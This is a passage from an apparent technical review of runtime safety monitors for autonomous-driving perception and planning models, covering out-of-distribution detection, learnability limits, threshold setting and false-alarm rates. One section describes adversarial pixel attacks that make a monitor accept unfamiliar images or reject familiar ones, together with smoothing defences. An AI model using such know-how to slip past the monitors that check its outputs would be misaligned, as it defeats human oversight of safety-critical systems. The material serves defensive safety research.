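The subtraction separates disagreement from shared uncertainty. If one run gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.9 and another gives 0.1, their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69. Each run alone has an entropy of 0.33, so the score is about 0.37. If both runs give 0.5, the average and the individual runs all have an entropy of 0.69, so the score is zero. The monitor then raises no alarm, even though both runs are as uncertain as possible.

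Five networks need about five times the computing of one, which is a lot for a car that has to process many images a second. Despite the extra computing, the ensemble in Ray's test detected unfamiliar images slightly less well than a nearest-neighbour monitor, with an AUROC of 0.883 against 0.897. Ray's own method, a refined Mahalanobis distance, reached 0.948, but its last stage had trained on 5,000 photographs of house numbers, and other photographs of house numbers made up one of the three test sets. Neither an ensemble nor dropout can detect an error that all the networks or runs share.

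Checking consistency over time requires only one network. If a detector reports a pedestrian in three successive frames, misses them in the fourth and finds them again in the fifth, the fourth output is probably wrong, because people do not vanish for a fraction of a second. Monitors can also reject a detection with an impossible position or shape. These checks take little computing, but experts have to write them for each application. A consistency check also cannot catch a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every frame, because the outputs agree with one another.

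A second sensor can supply the missing evidence. If lidar measures a solid object where the camera network detects only empty road, at least one of them is wrong. Yatbaz and colleagues note that adding sensors only for monitoring is not always cost-effective. The comparison fails when both sensors have the same blind spot, for instance behind a parked van.

### Monitors trained on the detector's mistakes

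Engineers can also train a monitor directly on the detector's mistakes. They run the finished detector on labelled images, mark every image in which it missed something, and train a second, small network as the monitor to predict those marks from the detector's activations. The monitor learns to recognise the conditions in which the detector fails, familiar or not.

Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, built a monitor that reads four layers of a camera-based detector and learns how much weight to give each. It runs in less than a millisecond. On KITTI, a set of urban driving images, it reached an AUROC of 0.842 for one detector, against 0.735 for a monitor trained only on the detector's confidence scores. On the larger and more varied BDD100K set, the gap was smaller, with scores of 0.716 and 0.701.

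A monitor with a higher AUROC can still miss more errors at a given threshold. With another detector on KITTI, LFA had the highest AUROC, but at its chosen threshold it missed 21% of the images with errors, while a simpler monitor that used only the last layer missed 6%.

TRIM, the lidar monitor of Yatbaz and colleagues, summarises the detector's activations in each frame with simple statistics, such as the average and maximum of each channel. It passes the summaries of four successive frames to a small network, which runs in only 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Using several frames makes sense because a pedestrian often disappears behind an obstacle gradually. However, this raised the monitor's AUROC only slightly, from 0.686 with a single frame to 0.704.

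TRIM rejected 75.9% of the frames without a missed object when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the frames with one. The test set had 918 frames with errors and 5,101 without, so TRIM would catch about 870 bad frames and reject nearly 3,900 good ones. A car that slowed down at every alarm would hardly ever drive normally. Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as a lightweight supervisory signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

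### Comparing a detector with a second vision model

A monitor that uses only the detector's activations has no independent evidence about the scene. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) adds such evidence by running a second, more general vision model on the same image. This model, DINO, learned to represent images without human labels. The paper uses it to help predict whether YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, has missed a person.

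The monitor takes YOLOv8's features at three scales, suited to small, medium and large objects, and merges them. It also lets the merged features draw on DINO's description of the whole image. Two small networks then convert the YOLOv8 features and the DINO description into lists of 64 numbers, e₁ and e₂. The safety score is the cosine of the angle between them:

s = (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖)

A score near 1 means the two lists point in nearly the same direction. Zimmermann and colleagues trained the monitor to give high scores to photographs in which YOLOv8 had found everyone, and low scores to those in which it had missed someone. They left YOLOv8 and DINO unchanged. They based the score on the angle between the lists because two random lists of 64 numbers are usually close to perpendicular, so an input that neither model could represent meaningfully should produce a low score and a warning.

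They set the threshold so that the monitor rejected 5% of the safe photographs in a validation set from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. Then they measured person recall, the share of people whom YOLOv8 detected, on the images that the monitor accepted. On COCO test photographs it rose from 64.3% without a monitor to 84.5%, which cuts the share of missed people by more than half. With the same threshold, they also tested six kinds of image that differ from ordinary photographs:

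| Person recall on accepted images (%) | No monitor | Nearest neighbour | Zimmermann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 64.3 | 65.1 | 84.5 |
| Cartoons | 13.2 | 14.3 | 19.3 |
| Sketches | 24.9 | 32.7 | 29.5 |
| Paintings | 29.7 | 32.8 | 36.2 |
| Handmade objects | 31.5 | 38.5 | 37.0 |
| Tattoos | 9.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1 | 68.3 | 71.4 |
| Average of the six shifted kinds | 29.1 | 32.8 | 34.2 |

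The average for the shifted images is low mainly because YOLOv8 finds only 29.1% of the people in them without any monitor. On the images that the new monitor accepts, recall is 5.1 percentage points higher, but YOLOv8 still misses about two thirds of the people. The nearest-neighbour monitor's gain was only 1.4 points smaller, and that monitor did better on sketches and handmade objects. The hope that unfamiliar inputs would produce a warning by default was therefore only partly fulfilled. The paper's conclusion gives a recall of 85% for both ordinary photographs and new visual domains, but its results contradict this for the new domains.

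In rain, snow and fog, the conditions that matter most for driving, the monitor reduced the share of missed people by about 16%. Zimmermann and colleagues do not state what share of all images the monitor rejected. A monitor can raise recall on accepted images simply by rejecting most of the crowded or difficult ones, and a car would need its fallback for each rejected image. The 5% limit on false alarms applies only to the ordinary photographs used to set it.

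The large gain on COCO seems to come from combining both models with training on labelled mistakes. Monitors that used DINO's description alone reached at most 69.1%. When the researchers kept both models but replaced the angle with an ordinary learned classifier, recall fell only to 83.7%, and the average on the shifted images did not change. The nearest-neighbour monitor had no labelled mistakes to learn from, so comparing it with the new monitor on COCO is not quite fair. The second model also requires significant extra computation, and Zimmermann and colleagues leave measuring the delay to future work.

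### Monitoring end-to-end driving models

Even a perfect monitor for missed objects can fail to warn of most collisions, because a driving model may detect another road user and still hit them. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined collisions of DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end driving model, in staged crash scenarios. The model had detected the other road user beforehand in 95.9% of the episodes that ended in a collision, and the share for a second model, SparseDrive, was 95.8%. The other road user counted as detected if the model picked them up at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres. Stricter and looser limits changed the shares by only a few points.

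The planned path is another possible signal. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) studied VAD, an end-to-end model that plans the car's positions for the next three seconds. They counted a plan as a failure if it averaged more than 2 metres from the path a human driver had taken. A small network given VAD's internal planning features predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.868. A network given only the car's own motion, the navigation command and the planned path reached 0.924, and adding the internal features did not improve that score. A manufacturer that buys a closed driving model might therefore be able to monitor it about as well without access to its internal features.

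Advani and colleagues also tested a novelty score, which measures how unusual the camera features are. When the definition of failure included collisions, the score had an AUROC of 0.500, the same as guessing.

Distance from the human path is an imperfect measure of danger, since a car that follows the same route slightly slower also departs from it. Some of the high scores came from telling turns apart from straight driving, because plans differ from the human path more often in turns. When Advani and colleagues looked only at sharp turns, none of the monitors could reliably predict which plans would head in the wrong direction. For plans that passed within a metre of another road user, the AUROC was only about 0.70, with or without access to the model's internals.

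Other monitors follow the whole driving system and try to predict the collision itself. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) trained one on how the modules of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, interact over time in a simulator. They point out that hand-written rules cover only the hazards someone thought of, and that a learned monitor depends on its initial training data. EvoEye therefore searches for simulated situations that resemble the monitor's mistakes and retrains it on them.

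The monitor takes 2.49 milliseconds to run, and its median warning time was between 2.8 and 4.2 seconds, depending on the scenario. A car that needs one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² takes about 3.8 seconds to stop from 50 km/h. It could therefore stop in time with the longer warnings, but could only slow down before the impact with the shorter ones.

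## What a monitor cannot learn from known data

Many runtime monitors learn what normal inputs look like from the same data that trained the monitored model. A better scoring method, a larger network or more training data usually improves such a monitor, but several researchers argue that some of its mistakes will remain because the training data do not contain the information needed to avoid them.

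### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Engineers look for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs because, according to Dario and colleagues, neural networks tend to perform well on data from the training distribution and worse on other data. Guérin and colleagues tested how much safety OOD detection could provide at best by simulating a detector that never makes a mistake. They knew which dataset each image came from, so they could determine the detector's decisions without building it.

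The study paired each of three familiar datasets, two of small photographs and one of house numbers, with nine OOD datasets, for 27 pairs in total. Of the nine, three contained classes the model had not been trained on, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the familiar test images, and three contained images with adversarial changes, which are small alterations chosen to cause errors. The study tested every pair on two network designs.

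The detector's recall is the share of the model's errors that it rejected. For new classes, the median recall was below 0.93, so in at least half of these experiments the detector let through more than 7% of the errors. The model made these errors on ordinary, in-distribution test images, which the detector correctly accepted. Recall was even lower for changed conditions and adversarial images.

Precision, the share of rejected outputs that were actually wrong, was always 1 for new classes, because a classifier cannot be right about an object whose class is not among its options. It was substantially lower for the other datasets, where the model was still right about many strange images.

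The accuracy figures for brightened photographs show both effects. The classifier would make about 630 errors on 10,000 ordinary photographs and about 4,480 on the same photographs with the brightness tripled. A perfect OOD detector accepts all the ordinary photographs and rejects all the brightened ones. It catches 4,480 of the 5,110 errors, a recall of 0.88, but it also discards 5,520 correct outputs.

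Recall also depends on how often unfamiliar inputs occur. If only 100 brightened photographs were mixed with the 10,000 ordinary ones, the classifier would make about 45 errors on the bright images and still make 630 on the rest, so the perfect detector's recall would be about 0.07. Recall could be similarly low in a car that spends nearly all its time in familiar conditions.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether they tested for wrong outputs or unfamiliar images. The activation boxes of Henzinger and colleagues caught the largest share of wrong outputs, but not of unfamiliar images. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend testing monitors on wrong outputs. They also improved the boxes slightly by building them without the training images that the classifier got wrong, which raised average recall from 0.75 to 0.77 and hardly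 changed precision.

### Features that training did not require

A monitor that reads a model's internal features can use only what the model has learned to represent. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network that distinguished airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. The network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks by features that dogs share, such as fur, so it did not need to learn any feature that separates cats from dogs. The dogs' feature vectors overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and a monitor based on the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5.

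Scores based on the classifier's confidence have a different problem, because they measure uncertainty about which known class to choose. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large standard collection, show objects from several classes. Classifiers are uncertain about even familiar photographs like these, and confidence scores separated them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, classifiers were as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belonged to none of their classes, as about familiar images.

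To estimate how much a better distance measure could achieve, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled feature vectors of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real monitor has no such examples of the unfamiliar images it will meet. If the oracle's AUROC is only 0.95, they count the missing 0.05 as irreducible error for any monitor that reads those features. This is an estimate, because a linear classifier can draw only a flat boundary and a curved one might separate the images better.

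The oracle also showed that monitors fail to use some of the information in the features. Only a few directions in feature space separate familiar from unfamiliar images, and the others add noise to the distance. Using the unfamiliar images to choose the best directions raised the Mahalanobis monitor's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so engineers can't choose them in advance.

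Li and colleagues then examined the usual remedies:

- **Larger models** learn more features, but slowly. The largest they tested, which had been pre-trained on internet-scale data, still had an irreducible error of over 5% on a difficult set of unfamiliar images.
- **Ensembles** disagree most where training data are scarce. More pictures of the known classes make the networks agree more, even about unknown objects. In a related test with a single network and a probability distribution over its last layer, detection became worse as the training data grew.
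- **An extra class for "anything else"** works if its examples resemble what comes later. The researchers trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Another remedy is to model how probable each input is under the familiar distribution and reject improbable ones. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional counterexample in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs are normally distributed with means of 0 and 2, both with standard deviation 1. The correct model of the familiar data gives −2 and +2 the same low probability, although +2 is much more likely to be unfamiliar. Its AUROC works out to about 0.86. A wrong model, with its mean placed far below zero, treats larger inputs as less probable and reaches about 0.92. Telling the two groups apart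 depends on how probable an input is under the unfamiliar distribution relative to the familiar one, and familiar data provide no estimate of the probability under the unfamiliar distribution.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found a similar gap in 19 settings across seven datasets. A classifier trained on labelled unfamiliar examples reached an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no monitor without such examples closed the gap. But the gap was sometimes small. In a test on scanned documents, with memos as the unfamiliar class, the classifier scored 0.985 and the Mahalanobis distance, which uses no unfamiliar examples, scored 0.937. The dog experiment is an extreme case because its network learned from only three classes.

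A very low score can also come from a faulty test. One of Balachandran's monitors at first scored 0.326 on the memos, far worse than guessing. The memos were supposed to be unfamiliar, but they were still in the data that defined normal documents. After he removed them and retrained the model, the monitor scored 0.911.

### What the learnability theorems prove

Experiments test particular monitors, so they can't rule out a better one. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied whether any algorithm could succeed. Their learner receives n labelled examples of familiar data and none of unfamiliar data. It must then classify familiar inputs correctly and reject inputs from unknown classes. The risk R of a classifier is the average cost of its errors. OOD detection is learnable for a given collection of situations if there is an algorithm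 A such that, in every one of them,

E[R(A(S)) − min R(h)] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) → 0 as n grows

Here S is the training sample, A(S) is the classifier the algorithm produces from it, and the minimum is over all classifiers h the algorithm could produce. With enough familiar data, the algorithm must come as close as desired to the best of these classifiers. The same ε(n) must work for every situation in the collection, because the training sample does not identify which one applies.

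This is impossible if the collection includes every situation, since familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose a crude sensor can produce only three images, A, B and C. Familiar objects produce A and B equally often, while unfamiliar objects produce B and C equally often. The monitor should accept A and reject C, but the best decision for B depends on how common unfamiliar objects are:

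| Share of unfamiliar objects | Errors if the monitor accepts B | Errors if the monitor rejects B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 45% |
| 90% | 45% | 5% |

The training data contain only familiar objects, so they carry no information about this share. A million more examples would confirm that familiar objects produce A and B equally often, but the learner would still have no basis for deciding what to do with B.

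Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be impossible even without overlap. For ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension, which measures how many inputs the available classifiers can label in every possible way, is usually enough. Fixed-size neural networks generally meet this condition, but it is not enough for detection. For standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only a finite number of images, but that number is so large that the guarantee has little practical use.

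*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened this result and disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when detection is learnable. The counterexample uses rules that accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. Each familiar example rules out one number as the exception, but infinitely many remain possible.

They also proved that if a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α) in every situation where familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. With α = 0.1, this limit is 9%. A monitor that accepts everything is wrong 10% of the time, so learning from familiar data hardly helps in the worst case.

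Both papers also contain positive results. Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of learnability. In the uniform kind, the learner can state in advance how many examples will be enough. In the non-uniform kind, it eventually succeeds but can't set such a limit beforehand. This makes several cases possible that had looked hopeless:

| Assumption about the data | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
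|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| A known minimum distance separates them | Possible | Possible if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one of them changes smoothly, within known limits | Possible | Possible if the familiar region has a known maximum size |

In the second case, where every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one, the monitor can draw a ball of radius τ around each training example and accept only inputs that fall inside one. It never accepts an unfamiliar input. It rejects many familiar inputs at first, but fewer as training examples are added. This method resembles the nearest-neighbour monitors that engineers already use, and Fang and colleagues proved that such a monitor can succeed under similar conditions.

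Fang and colleagues note that the conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that OOD detectors do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data have convenient properties, such as a gap. A useful monitor may therefore still be possible, but the theorems show that its success depends on an assumption about unfamiliar data that familiar data can't confirm.

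The gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs must also exist in whatever the monitor measures. Pictures of dogs and cats look different, but the network's feature vectors for them overlapped. Fang and colleagues leave the theory of such near cases open. Even a perfect solution would miss errors on familiar inputs, because these theorems concern only the detection of unfamiliar ones.

A monitor without labels can miss wrong outputs. Suppose a country changes the meaning of a road sign but not its appearance. A monitor that uses only the car's images and the model will make the same decisions as before, although the right answers have changed. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related result for prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers meant to include the right one with a chosen probability. When conditions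 change, no method can make these lists both reliable and usefully short for every class without either labels or an assumption about how right answers relate to inputs. According to *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), researchers often assume that they know what causes the data to change, or that only certain kinds of change can occur.

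Monitoring without labels can work under suitable assumptions. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a test for whether a change in the data has made a model worse. The test's false-alarm rate stays close to a chosen level if the model had enough training data. The test needs a large sample of new inputs, so it suits a manufacturer checking a fleet better than a car judging a single image.

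### Inputs chosen to fool the monitor

An attacker can search for the cases that a monitor handles badly. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) studies attacks that alter an unfamiliar image so that the monitor accepts it, and attacks that alter a familiar image so that the monitor rejects it. The first kind lets a dangerous output through, while the second could make a car slow down or stop for no reason.

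Their attacker has full access to the network and adjusts each pixel slightly in the direction that most changes the monitor's score. As a defence, Stoica and colleagues add random noise to 25 copies of the image and score each copy. They use the median score, and if it is high enough they add a bonus that is larger when the scores agree closely, since scores for unfamiliar images tend to vary more. The table gives the AUROC for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, with and without this smoothing:

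| Largest change to a pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255 | Softmax, attack to cause acceptance | Softmax, attack to cause rejection | Smoothed softmax, attack to cause acceptance | Smoothed softmax, attack to cause rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

An AUROC of 0.04 means that altered unfamiliar images nearly always score as more normal than familiar ones. Smoothing helps considerably, but even then the monitor is hardly better than guessing under the strongest attack. The attacks targeted the original score rather than the smoothed one, so an attacker who targeted the whole defence might weaken the monitor further.

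Making the classifier itself resistant to attack does not solve the problem. *HALO* (2025) argues from a small two-dimensional example that training must include attacks on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

Detecting an altered image might seem easier than classifying it correctly, since the monitor only has to notice that something is wrong. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that there is not much difference. Suppose a classifier with an option to reject labels an original photograph correctly. Suppose also that it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version up to a distance ε from the original. Tramèr converts it into a classifier that always gives the right label for alterations up to ε/2:

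1. If the detector accepts the altered image, use its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use that label.

The search always succeeds, because the original photograph is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector's label for it must be right.

The search is far too slow for practical use, but it can be used to check claims about detectors. When Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors, the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than any that existed. Later tests broke many of these detectors completely. The proof covers small alterations to inputs that the model would otherwise classify correctly, so it does not apply to detecting new objects.

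An attacker can also cause a needless fallback without altering an image. *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact of a C-V2X Denial-of-Service Flooding* (2026) simulates automated cars that receive the state of traffic lights by radio. A transmitter near a junction floods them with junk messages. After half a second without a valid message, a car treats its information as out of date, and one second later it switches to a fallback policy. Under one policy, the car continues on its own sensors, which can't detect a red light in the simulation, so it may drive into the junction. The monitor correctly detects the loss of signal, but the attacker has used it to put the car in a more dangerous mode.

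### Evidence from outside the familiar data

These limits weaken when the monitor has evidence from outside the known data and the model. Another sensor can provide this, such as a lidar that checks the camera network, although the two can share a blind spot. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring the sensor data, the surroundings and the flow of data as well as the model, and doing so over several timescales. A warehouse robot may lose its lighting in an instant, while the plants around a farm robot change over weeks.

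Physical constraints apply to unfamiliar scenes as well as familiar ones. If a detector shows a pedestrian moving 3 metres in a tenth of a second, that implies a speed of 30 metres per second. A monitor can reject this output without knowing where the pedestrian is. However, many wrong outputs are physically possible, such as a report of an empty road when a person is on it.

Labelled failures give a monitor some of the unfamiliar data it would otherwise lack. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes robot monitors that use two models, one trained on successful attempts and one on failures. Each model measures how unusual the robot's current internal state is compared with its own training data, and the monitor subtracts the failure model's measurement from the success model's. A state that is unusual for a success but ordinary for a failure gets a high score. A new way of succeeding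 may be unusual compared with both sets of data, in which case its score need not be high.

Engineers can collect only the failures that have already happened. Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor, trained on labelled mistakes, helped much less on kinds of image missing from its training data. OOD detection can partly make up for this weakness. In tests on language models, *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) found that a small trained monitor combined with OOD detection outperformed a trained monitor 20 times larger.

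Later observations can also reveal a car's earlier errors. If the car first detects a pedestrian at 15 metres, engineers can go back and label the earlier images in which it should have detected that person. When a model predicts where other road users will go, the car can observe the right answer a few seconds later, without any labelling. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) tracks the size of the prediction errors over time and raises an alarm when their pattern changes. A stricter limit on false alarms generally delays the detection of real changes. The car also can't fully check a three-second prediction until three seconds have passed, and by then it has already acted on it.

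## Testing the monitor and setting its threshold

A monitor makes a car safer by rejecting wrong outputs, but it can also reject correct ones, which makes the car less useful. Engineers can measure both effects on labelled test data. AUROC alone is not enough, because it summarises performance across all possible thresholds and a car runs with only one.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

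Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that suit any monitor. In the simple version that Dario and colleagues use, each measure is a share of all n test images. As before, f(x) is the model's output for image x and Ω(x) is the right answer. Let m(x) be 1 if the monitor rejects the output and 0 if it accepts it. Then:

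- Safety gain: SG = (number of images with f(x) ≠ Ω(x) and m(x) = 1) / n
- Residual hazard: RH = (number of images with f(x) ≠ Ω(x) and m(x) = 0) / n
- Availability cost: AC = (number of images with f(x) = Ω(x) and m(x) = 1) / n

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the model's error rate. The monitor's recall is the safety gain divided by that error rate, and its false-alarm rate is the availability cost divided by the share of correct outputs.

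Engineers can also work out how often the car will act on a wrong output. The monitor rejects a fraction SG + AC of all images, so the error rate among those it accepts is RH / (1 − SG − AC).

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested their runway detector on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in the training data. The detector, a small version of YOLOv5, was wrong on 20.2% of the images. They then added the monitors described earlier, which check the aircraft's position and attitude, the image statistics, and the activation boxes. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the first three.

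| Monitors in use | SG | RH | AC | Images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 21% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19% | 19.9% |
| Activation boxes | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 11% | 18.1% |
| Position and attitude + boxes | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 28% | 17.6% |
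| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 41% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the detector's errors (about 215 of 447), but they also rejected 688 images on which the detector was right. Of the about 1,310 images they accepted, the detector was wrong on 232, or 17.7%, only slightly below the original error rate of 20.2%.

Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, so the monitors' 48% was only slightly better than chance. The model was wrong on about 38% of the images that the activation boxes rejected, compared with 22% for each of the other two monitors.

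Adding image statistics to the other two monitors did not lower the error rate among accepted images. The combined monitor rejected another 13% of all images, and the model was wrong on about 17.6% of these, the same share as among the images that the other two monitors had accepted.

Some of the lost availability may be acceptable, because some test images were outside the ODD and designers may want the system to reject these even when the detector happens to be right. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors leave too little availability for safety-critical use.

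### When the images are damaged

In a second test, Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of damage to all 2,212 images, each at three strengths. They left out the monitor of position and attitude, which cannot detect such damage. The table shows five of the 15 conditions:

| Damage | Model's error rate | Image statistics: SG | Image statistics: AC | Activation boxes: SG | Activation boxes: AC |
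|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.311 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| Heavy fog | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| Light noise | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.679 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Heavy noise | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

On undamaged images, the activation boxes caught as many errors as the image statistics with less than half the loss of availability. On damaged images, the image statistics caught far more errors in most conditions. The two monitors caught about the same number of errors only under light and medium frosted blur.

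However, the image-statistics monitor often caught errors by rejecting nearly every image. In five of the 15 conditions, including heavy noise, the safety gain and the availability cost add up to 1, which means the monitor rejected every image. In light fog it did worse than chance, rejecting 37% of the wrong outputs and 41% of the right ones, so the error rate among accepted images rose from 24.2% to 25.5%.

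Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for damaged images because such damage is relatively rare. They recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and using the activation boxes on the rest. Rejecting damaged images is reasonable if the aircraft has another way to find the runway in fog.

### From wrong outputs to accidents

Counting images treats every error as equally dangerous. But mistaking a stop sign for a 30 km/h limit is worse than mistaking a 30 limit for a 20. The full version of the three measures therefore compares consequences. Let R_S be the total safety score of everything that happens after an output, and R_M the total score for progress with the trip. Averaged over all situations,

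SG = R_S(model with monitor) − R_S(model alone)

RH = R_S(perfect model) − R_S(model with monitor)

AC = R_M(model alone) − R_M(model with monitor)

Guerin and colleagues compared the two versions in a driving simulator. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the car braked if its detector found a person in a danger zone ahead. The monitor checked the image contrast and looked for objects that appeared too suddenly, and any alarm stopped the car. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with smoke, sun flare, noise and other damage to the images:

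| What the researchers counted | SG | RH | AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong detections in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three quarters of the errors and rarely interfered by the first count, but by the second it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. Once the car stopped, it did not move again until the end of the run, so a single false alarm near the start eliminated almost all of that run's driving time. These figures still overstate the monitor's performance in one respect, because the simulated car stopped instantly.

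False alarms can also reduce safety. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for drones making emergency landings. If the monitor rejects every landing zone, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is. The safety gain was 0.805 when they scored the monitor on each possible zone separately, but only 0.108 when they scored the place where the drone would land.

### Choosing the threshold

A stricter threshold lowers the residual hazard and raises the availability cost. Yatbaz and colleagues measured this trade-off for TRIM, their lidar monitor, on a test set in which 15.25% of the frames contained a missed object. The last two columns below follow from their figures:

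| Bad frames caught | Good frames rejected | All frames rejected | Bad frames among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 28% | 10.6% |
| 80% | 50% | 55% | 6.7% |
| 90% | 64% | 68% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 76% | 79% | 3.6% |

Every version of the monitor had to reject more than 90% of the good frames to catch 99% of the bad ones. No threshold makes TRIM both safe and convenient, so a manufacturer has to decide how much a missed error matters compared with a false alarm.

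Suppose accepting a wrong output is 100 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. If p is the probability that the output is wrong, rejecting it is better when 100p > 1 − p, or when p is above about 1%. If a false alarm causes an emergency stop on a motorway, the ratio is much lower, so the threshold for p should be higher. The calculation requires a reliable estimate of p, but most monitor scores are not probabilities.

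In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) give an example of matching the threshold to the response an alarm triggers. They monitored Alpamayo 1.5, an Nvidia driving model that writes out its reasoning before planning a path. A language model judge scored how well the path matched the manoeuvre in the text, from 1 to 5. When their best monitor raised an alarm only for a score of 1, 77% to 88% of its alarms were correct, depending on the judge, but it caught only 27% to 42% of the mismatches. They suggest this setting for a disruptive response, such as a fallback manoeuvre. Raising an alarm for any score up to 4 caught at least 88% of the mismatches, but fewer than half of the alarms were correct, which suits a minor response such as saving the plan for later review.

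Engineers can't assume that a threshold that works for one trained monitor will work for another. Yatbaz and colleagues trained TRIM three times from different random starting points and used a threshold of 0.5 each time. The three versions caught 66% of the bad frames on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

### Rare failures and frequent alarms

Test sets usually contain many more failures than ordinary driving does. The runway detector was wrong on a fifth of its test images, and a car whose perception failed that often would not be allowed on the road. When failures are rare, most alarms are false, even with a good monitor.

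Suppose a model makes one serious error in 10,000 decisions. The monitor catches 95% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 1% of the right outputs. In a million decisions, this gives:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong (100 decisions) | 95 | 5 |
| Model right (999,900 decisions) | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Over a million decisions, only 95 of the monitor's 10,094 alarms are real, which is less than 1%, and the monitor misses five errors. At ten decisions a second, a million decisions take about 28 hours of driving, so the car would have a false alarm every ten seconds on average. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

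Alarms in traffic should also be measured per event rather than per decision, because one dangerous situation lasts for many frames. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) therefore groups consecutive frames into events. Its best monitor warned of 34% to 54% of the collision episodes with one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% with one every 30 seconds. The validation data contained only 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure a rate such as one false alarm per hour.

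Another approach limits false alarms over a whole episode, such as a trip. If a monitor has a 1% false-alarm rate at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 400 steps is 98%. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that accumulates evidence and keeps the probability of any false alarm during the episode below a chosen limit. It monitors a barrier certificate, a learned function that is supposed to show that the system will stay in safe states. Engineers can make the monitor more cautious about raising alarms early in the episode, which avoids unnecessary ones but can delay detecting a real problem.

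### Waiting for several alarms

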